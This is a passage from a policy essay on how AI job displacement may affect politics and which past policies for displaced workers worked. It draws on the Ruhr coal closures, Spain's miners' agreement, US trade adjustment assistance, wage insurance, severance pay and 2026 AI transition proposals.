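Workers who lose out to machines don't necessarily blame the machines. Antoniades and colleagues describe experiments in which people imagined losing their jobs to AI. Some participants felt less secure, but there was little sign of a revolt against the technology. People continue to blame trade and immigration for their insecurity, which sustains support for the far right. AI could therefore increase anti-immigrant voting even if no party mentions AI. However, imagining a job loss is a weak substitute for experiencing one, and the wording of the scenario can strongly affect the answers.

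In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what they valued in their jobs. Those who worked mainly for the pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. But people who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status showed the steepest rise in political pessimism, and in the sense that the system is "rigged", when they expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry.

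This resembles one interpretation of East Germany, in which money did not replace what people had lost. Jacobs's survey, which Google DeepMind supported, measured attitudes rather than votes. It also can't show that fear of AI causes political anger, because pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians.

#### The vote against data centres

In November 2026, Americans in 41 local contests voted on measures concerning data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The side opposing development won 40 of them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Democrats who had promised to halt new construction also won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026).

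Most of the evidence suggests that other concerns mattered more to these results than anger about AI taking jobs. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life.

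The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition grew by 12 percentage points in a few months, while people's expectations of how AI would affect the country hardly changed. Those expectations were already very negative about jobs, so they may have helped make people suspicious, but they can't easily explain the sudden increase. The pollster Seb Wride argues instead, in ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* (2026), that opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general, and that data centres give people something concrete to oppose.

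AI was also a low priority in the election as a whole. Mills quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote, though many wanted the Democrats to crack down on AI companies. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had supported rapid AI adoption. This proves little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won had also supported it.

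#### Office workers and miners

Educated workers in cities may react to job loss differently from miners and factory workers. *The collar flip* (2025), by the polling firm Focaldata, reports that the areas of Britain most exposed to AI resemble the places that voted to remain in the EU. Many residents of these areas are comfortable with immigration, so a party that blames immigrants for lost jobs may have less appeal. Residents might support higher taxes on AI companies or stronger protection against dismissal. They are also more likely to vote and to know how to lobby, so governments may respond to them sooner than they did to the coalfields.

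*Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* found that graduates who feel threatened by technology also change their party preferences, with significant effects on support for right-wing populists. People's views on immigration could harden too if they had to compete for the remaining jobs.

In Michigan, young union members told a Democratic adviser that they feared spending years training and going into debt for jobs that AI would then eliminate. Mills reports similar worries among Stanford students, including skilled programmers. A party could unite these groups around a demand for jobs or income, which would have been harder when factory closures hurt manual workers but left most graduates unharmed.

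Graduates who never get a first job may still be difficult to organise. They are scattered across many cities, and most can't tell whether AI, high interest rates or a cautious employer was responsible. The Tuzla workers, by contrast, all knew which firms had stopped paying them and which government had overseen the sale of those firms.

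## Which policies helped people adjust

Early retirement probably did most to protect older workers in declining industries. Topping up the pay of people who took lower-paid jobs also helped some of them return to work, while retraining succeeded mainly where employers were already hiring. Comparing these policies requires knowing how they affected income, employment, wellbeing and the next generation, but researchers have mostly measured income and employment. The OECD warns that there is little evidence on which policies work well.

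### The Ruhr's slow closure

Germany took about sixty years to close the Ruhr's mines, the last of which shut in December 2018. In 1968, under government pressure, most of the coal companies merged into a single firm, Ruhrkohle AG, which could move miners from a closing pit to one that stayed open. From the 1970s, older miners could stop work up to five years before their pension began and live on a bridging payment from the state. In the industry's last years, underground miners could do this from about 50. The firm and the union avoided compulsory dismissals.

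The pace of job cuts mattered because a firm that shrinks slowly can rely more on retirements and less on dismissals. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 65, and wants to halve its workforce. About 22 people retire each year, so if the firm stops hiring, it can get down to 500 in 23 years without dismissing anyone. If it has only five years, about 110 people retire and it has to dismiss about 390. Letting everyone retire at 50 would reduce the dismissals to about 60, but many of the retirees would need support for up to fifteen years.

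This approach protects current workers but hurts young people, because the firm stops hiring. The Ruhr gave young people other options by opening universities. It had none in 1960, but Bochum's opened in 1965, and Dortmund, Essen and Duisburg had their own by 1972. More than 250,000 students now study in the region. Many leave after graduating, but the universities also created jobs that did not depend on coal.

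Taxpayers and electricity customers spent well over €100 billion on subsidies for German hard coal, and estimates that count more tax breaks are much higher. Even €100 billion would be about €170,000 for each of the roughly 600,000 people who worked in West German hard coal in 1957. Much of the money kept unprofitable pits open, so paying miners directly might have protected them for less.

People who worked for the mines' suppliers had much less protection. A mechanic who repaired mining machinery for an outside company could lose his job because a pit closed, but he did not qualify for a miner's bridging payment. Steelworkers lost jobs in the same decades, and unemployment in the Ruhr reached about 15% in the late 1980s. In Gelsenkirchen, an old coal and steel city, about two in five children live in households on basic income support. Recent immigration explains part of that, but slow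 closure and new universities didn't secure the next generation's prospects everywhere.

The miners themselves probably did well. They kept a regular income, and the German evidence on retirement suggests they also kept more of their social standing than unemployed people do. But no similar German coalfield closed quickly, so nobody can say how much of this was due to the slow pace and how much to Germany's strong economy and welfare state.

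### Spain's agreement with its miners

Spain closed most of its remaining coal mines at the end of 2018, when the industry was already tiny. That October, the Socialist government signed an agreement with the mining unions and employers that covered about a thousand miners and contractors. Miners over 48 could retire early. Younger ones could take a lump sum, retrain or apply for jobs restoring the land around the mines. The government promised to invest €250 million in the mining areas over the following decade, or about €250,000 for each job lost.

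The political scientists Bolet, Green and González-Eguino compared voting in coal-mining municipalities with voting in similar places without mines, before and after the agreement. They estimate that the agreement raised the Socialists' vote share in the mining municipalities by about 1.8 percentage points in 2019. This is good evidence that a government can close an industry without losing the workers' votes if it negotiates with and compensates them.

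The study measured votes, so it can't show whether the miners found good jobs or whether their children will do well. The election came only months after the agreement, so voters were judging a promise. And Spain could afford to be generous because so few people were involved. At €250,000 per job, compensating a million workers would cost €250 billion.

### Britain's late repairs

Britain closed its mines much faster and tried to repair the damage afterwards. In the mid-1980s, the state coal company offered miners about £1,000 for each year of service if they left. A miner with twenty years' service could receive about £20,000, but losing a mining job in that period typically cost a miner four to six years' pay.

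The main regeneration programmes followed a 1998 government task force report, more than a decade after the first big wave of closures. They cleaned up more than a hundred old colliery sites, prepared land for offices and warehouses, and paid for local projects such as training and community centres. The government committed about £1 billion, or roughly £5,000 for each mining job lost after 1980. That does not include redundancy pay or the sickness benefits many former miners lived on.

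In 2009, Britain's National Audit Office criticised the government for not knowing how many of the new jobs would have come anyway. The cleaned-up sites attracted warehouses, but many miners were over 50 by the time the land was ready, and warehouse work did not suit those with bad backs. A programme that prepared sites and training before the mines closed might have reached these miners. The OECD recommends identifying the workers at risk, checking their ages and skills, and setting up an assistance programme before anyone announces a closure.

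### Retraining under trade adjustment assistance

The United States has relied more on helping individual workers. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reviews trade adjustment assistance, which Congress created more than sixty years ago for people who lost jobs to imports. Workers applied as a group, and a government investigator decided whether imports had caused the job losses. Members of approved groups could get funding for training and longer unemployment payments while they studied.

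The economist Benjamin Hyman measured the effects by comparing workers whose applications went to lenient investigators with workers whose applications went to strict ones. The lenient investigators approved far more applications, and which investigator a group got was largely a matter of chance, so the comparison is close to a randomised experiment. Hyman estimates that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, partly because more of them had jobs. Their annual advantage shrank over time and had disappeared after about ten years.

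An official evaluation published in 2012 was much more negative. It found that four years after losing their jobs, participants were still earning less than similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. It estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because people who enter a training programme may have worse prospects in ways that survey data miss. The evaluation also covered only four years, part of which participants spent in class instead of earning.

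Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, argue that past transition programmes did little for the workers involved and raised costs for everyone else. The official evaluation supports their argument, but Hyman's results do not.

The main failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, was that it helped so few people. Equitable Growth concludes that it missed many of the workers it was meant for. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in 2013 that in areas hit by Chinese imports, federal disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments under the programme. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

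A similar programme for AI would have even more trouble deciding who qualifies. An investigator can check whether a furniture factory's customers switched to imports, but it's much harder to show that AI eliminated a job when the company's sales were also falling and it stopped replacing people who left. Workers could wait months for a decision, and those whose employers denied using AI might get nothing.

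### Retraining without jobs to go to

Training can't help much if nobody is hiring. General Motors closed its plant in Janesville, Wisconsin, in 2008, as the recession was eliminating other jobs in the area. For the book *Janesville*, the journalist Amy Goldstein had economists compare laid-off workers who retrained at the local technical college with those who did not. Those who had retrained earned less and were less likely to have steady work.

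People who found a job quickly had no reason to enrol, so this doesn't prove that the courses did harm. But it does show that a certificate may be worth little in a town that has just lost its main employer. The OECD also cites research suggesting that changing industry can cost workers more than changing region, and a bookkeeper displaced by AI might have to do both.

Training works much better when employers help design it. In sectoral programmes, staff screen applicants, teach skills that particular local employers need, help trainees find jobs and stay in touch afterwards. Katz and colleagues reviewed several randomised trials of these programmes and found that participants earned between 14% and 39% more in the year after training. According to Hanson, some pay for themselves within five years.

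Most participants in these trials had low incomes, so a displaced manager might gain less. The programmes have also been hard to expand. Hanson reports that results often get worse when another organisation copies a successful programme, and that employers hesitate to promise jobs to graduates. The local boards that oversee publicly funded training add to the problem, because the United States has more than 600 of them and their boundaries have little to do with where people commute.

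#### The Austrian Steel Foundation

Austria's Steel Foundation was more ambitious. The state-owned steel company VOEST-Alpine set it up in 1987 while cutting thousands of jobs. Displaced workers could spend up to four years there. They started with several weeks of career guidance, then took training that ranged from a short course to a full vocational qualification. The company, the unemployment insurance system and the trainees helped pay for it, and steelworkers who had kept their jobs contributed a small part of their wages.

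The economist Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found that participants had higher wages and spent more time in work over the following five years than displaced steelworkers who had not joined. More motivated workers may have been more likely to join, which would exaggerate the effect. Austria also had low unemployment, so there were jobs for trainees when they finished. Still, four years is long enough to learn a new trade, while a standard course of a few months usually isn't.

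#### Serbia and Romania

Beautiful Serbia, a programme in Serbia and Montenegro in the mid-2000s, gave disadvantaged unemployed people vocational training and then a temporary job renovating public buildings. The economists Bonin and Rinne compared participants with similar people who did not take part. The programme had only a limited effect on whether people found work afterwards, but a much stronger one on how they felt about their lives. An evaluation that counted only employment would have missed this second effect. The result fits the evidence from job guarantees that work can improve wellbeing even if it doesn't lead to an ordinary job.

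Rodríguez-Planas and Benus compared four Romanian programmes from the late 1990s. Training, help with starting a business, and job-search and relocation services all improved participants' economic results. The fourth, temporary public jobs, made people less likely to find regular work later, perhaps because they had less time to look for it. So a public job may make someone happier while it lasts but reduce their chances of moving to a regular job. This drawback matters much less where there are few other jobs.

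### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays laid-off workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Economists have promoted it for decades. Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) proposed a national programme when American companies were moving office jobs abroad. Litan later argued for it again as a way to keep laid-off workers in the labour force (Brookings, 2016).

The United States tried wage insurance on a small scale within trade adjustment assistance. Workers aged 50 or over who took a job paying no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and, because of the cap, $4,000 in the second.

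*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, discussed in Marketplace, 2024) compares people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs, and so eligible for the programme, with people who were just under. The two groups should otherwise be almost the same, so any differences are probably due to the insurance. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and they earned about $18,000 more over four years. The researchers estimate that the programme paid for itself, because participants paid more tax and claimed less in other benefits.

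This is some of the best evidence for any of these policies, but it covers workers aged about 50 who had lost jobs to trade. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months. It had little effect on employment, possibly because many of the workers would have found similar work anyway.

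Wage insurance would suit displaced professionals who could find other work, but only at lower pay. It would have done less for the British miners, because the American insurance stopped after two years and the miners were still losing income fifteen years after they left the pits. Wage insurance also can't help graduates who never get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

None of these studies of retraining or wage insurance followed the participants' children. A parent's steadier income probably helps the children, but nobody has measured by how much.

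### Severance pay

Lump sums are quick and simple, and they let workers decide how to use the money. In 1997, Romania offered its miners about 12 to 20 months' pay to leave voluntarily. In the Jiu Valley, the country's main coalfield, roughly half the miners had left within two years. The area had few other employers, and many families spent the money on household goods and everyday expenses. When it ran out, they had no wage and no miner's pension to look forward to.

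Poland was more careful in its reforms of 1998–2002. It gave younger miners, who had more time to build another career, a lump sum to leave. Miners close to retirement could instead take leave on about 75% of their pay until their pension started. Some of the younger miners still struggled to find work.

The Jiu Valley has no good comparison group, so we can't tell what would have happened there without severance. Better evidence comes from Austria, where workers qualified for two months' severance pay after three years in a job. Card, Chetty and Weber compared people just above and just below that limit. Severance made people 8% to 12% less likely to find a job in any given week, and those who received it did not end up in better-paid jobs. The delay is a small drawback given the security severance provides, but the lack of any pay gain suggests that severance alone does not help people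 find better work.

### Help for places

Some governments have tried to bring jobs to the workers instead. American states and cities mostly do this by offering tax breaks to large companies. Hanson reports a growing consensus that these tax breaks bring little benefit for what they cost. They can build up a particular industry in a chosen place, but they mostly move jobs from one place to another. Between 2011 and 2019, for example, authorities in Kansas and Missouri spent large sums persuading firms to cross the state line within the Kansas City area, where many workers presumably kept the same job and commuted to a new location.

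Hanson suggests that part of the problem is how development agencies measure success. An agency that counts every job at the companies it recruits has no reason to ask whether those jobs would have come anyway or whether another local firm lost staff.

Subsidies for smaller firms have done better. Criscuolo and colleagues studied British grants to companies that invested in struggling areas, using changes in European rules that made some places eligible for more money. Raising the maximum share of an investment that a grant could cover by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. All of the increase came from small firms, while large companies took the money without expanding.

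Cheaper labour doesn't always lead to more hiring either. In 2002, Sweden cut payroll taxes by 10 percentage points for firms in its sparsely populated north. Bennmarker and colleagues found no increase in employment at existing firms. These firms passed on part of the savings as higher wages, so the tax cut helped their existing workers but few people without jobs.

#### Public investment

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933, is the most famous attempt to develop a poor region through public investment. It spent decades building dams, power plants, roads and schools in part of Appalachia. Hanson describes research that found that manufacturing employment there rose permanently, but that losses elsewhere in the country offset the gain. The investment may still have been worthwhile, because the people it helped were much poorer than average.

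Attracting jobs from other regions is more useful when only some regions have high unemployment. Moving a factory from a rich city to a coal town may do more good than harm, since the city's workers can find other jobs more easily. If AI displaced workers everywhere, each region would be trying to attract jobs from places that also needed them.

#### Moving government offices

Governments can move their own jobs without persuading any company. After a review in 2004, Britain moved about 25,000 civil service jobs out of London and the south-east. Giulia Faggio found that every ten jobs moved to an area led to about eleven more in local private firms, mostly in services. But some of those firms probably moved from nearby neighbourhoods, so the gain for the wider region was smaller.

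Some of these jobs went to civil servants who moved with their offices, not to people who had been out of work. Relocating government offices would also be less useful in an AI transition, since much of their work is the kind that AI can do. A town that relied on a benefits office for jobs could lose its main employer a second time.

### The AI proposals of 2026

American policy groups published many plans for displaced workers in 2026. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the possible responses into four types:

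- **Brakes** slow the automation of jobs without discouraging the use of AI in general.
- **Steers** encourage workers to enter safer occupations and employers to use AI in ways that make work better.
- **Buffers** reduce the harm to people who lose work, for example through unemployment insurance or retraining.
- **Shifts** change the role of paid work itself, through a shorter working week, for instance, or public ownership of AI wealth.

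#### Brakes

Some limits on replacing workers with AI are already law. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would protect truck drivers and media workers, or make employers assess the effect on jobs before they automate. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says its economic proposals aim "to buy time" for workers, firms and governments to adapt.

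The Ruhr's experience supports slowing job loss, but only if people use the extra time to prepare. Retirement reduced the mining workforce while new universities gave young people other options. A ban on AI that only delayed layoffs by five years would leave workers older and no better prepared. Slowing job loss also has drawbacks that don't appear in a government budget. Germans paid for expensive coal partly through their electricity bills, and a ban on AI counselling could leave some people with no counselling.

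#### Steers

Brookings recommends training many more people as nurses and skilled building workers, because employers in these fields can't fill their vacancies. This kind of retraining has worked because the jobs already exist, but the number of vacancies limits how many people it can help. If a hospital network needs 500 nurses and 2,000 displaced office workers train for the jobs, most of them won't get one, and nurses' pay may fall.

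Policies that try to influence employers have much less evidence behind them. Lawmakers in New York have proposed taxing companies that replace workers with machines, or withholding subsidies from them. American experience with tax breaks suggests that companies would take money for keeping workers they already intended to keep.

#### Buffers

Retraining alone does not produce good jobs, as Brookings points out. The evidence from trade adjustment assistance and Janesville doesn't support the more confident view of Third Way, a centrist think tank, that skills are "the most powerful defense against technological disruption".

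Existing efforts are also small compared with the job losses in the more alarming forecasts. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, launched a $500 million non-profit in June to help workers through the transition. Fortune (2026) also reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, which would leave the fund with $20 for each lost job. The fund could still help test which programmes work before governments expand them.

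Litan argues in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* that insuring workers against AI disruption would be affordable. Whether it would be depends heavily on how many people need it. At $10,000 per displaced worker, the maximum under the old American wage insurance, covering the roughly 142,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion. Covering 25 million lost jobs would cost $250 billion, or $50 billion a year for five years. The United States could afford that too, but only if most of these people found new jobs before the payments ran out.

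Unemployment insurance has the same limitation. American benefits usually last no more than six months. Hanson reports that the more generous payments after 2008 helped families keep up their spending and had little effect on total employment. He recommends tying benefits more closely to local conditions. Local adjustments would suit a coal county better than an AI transition, in which paralegals all over the country might be out of work while unemployment in each of their cities stayed low. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well.

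Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses does not justify delaying help for workers. Britain's experience strongly supports acting early, since its main regeneration money came too late for many miners. Jacob Leibenluft, who wrote Equitable Growth's earlier paper on trade assistance, concludes that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers some choice. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* endorses these lessons. A benefit for anyone who loses a job meets these conditions better than one that requires proof that AI caused the loss.

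In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Evidence from the Ruhr, Spain and the Austrian Steel Foundation suggests that programmes work better when workers' representatives help design them. But the unions in those cases already represented most of the affected workers. According to Brookings, fewer than 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI are among the least unionised. Hertel-Fernandez hopes that running benefits would help unions recruit members, which is plausible but would take years.

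The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* combines compulsory severance pay with government jobs and a tax on excess profits. Experience in the Jiu Valley suggests that severance would be the weakest of these measures if used alone. Public jobs would give people work once their severance ran out.

#### Shifts

A shorter working week could spread the remaining work among more people. If a firm with 100 workers on 40-hour weeks came to need only 3,200 hours of work a week, it could lay off 20 of them or cut everyone's week to 32 hours. The shorter week would cut each worker's pay by 20% unless someone made up the difference. None of the declining regions tried this on a large enough scale to show whether it works for decades.

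Other proposals would give people a share of AI's profits. Brookings reports that Anthropic has suggested an investment account for every American, and that OpenAI has discussed a public wealth fund. *Supporting Workers in an AI World*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, describes a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced in September for a federal trust fund that large AI companies would pay for. The regions offer little direct evidence on these plans, because their industries were losing money and had few profits to share. The closest comparison is the pensions and other transfers that supported the Ruhr and East Germany, paid for by taxpayers in the rest of the country.

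### When there are no other jobs

*Resilient by Design* distinguishes between temporary and lasting job loss. If AI causes only short-term unemployment, governments should insure people's incomes and help them move to other work. If it causes lasting, large-scale joblessness, an income guarantee becomes more important than encouraging people to find a job. Most of the policies with good evidence behind them are for temporary job loss. The table's last column is a judgement, since no region has experienced near-total displacement.

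| Policy | Does it need other jobs to exist? | Under near-total displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, including employer-designed courses | Yes | Fails, because there are too few jobs to train for |
| Wage insurance | Yes | Pays almost nobody, because claimants must find a new job |
| Unemployment insurance | Yes, as a temporary payment | Runs out, unless it becomes a permanent income |
| Subsidies for employers | Yes, because firms must still want human workers | Mostly fails, or pays firms to keep people they don't need |
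| Relocated public offices | No private jobs, but government must still need staff | Helps few people if AI does the office work |
| Severance pay | Yes, unless it is large enough to live on | Delays poverty |
| Slower closure or limits on automation | No, while the old jobs last | Buys time but does not replace the income or work |
| Early retirement | No | Still works for older people; for a 30-year-old it becomes a basic income |
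| Public jobs | No private jobs, but there must be useful work for people to do | Could help, if people still value work done by humans |
| Guaranteed income or a share of AI profits | No | Can replace income if governments can tax or own AI, but not the other benefits of work |
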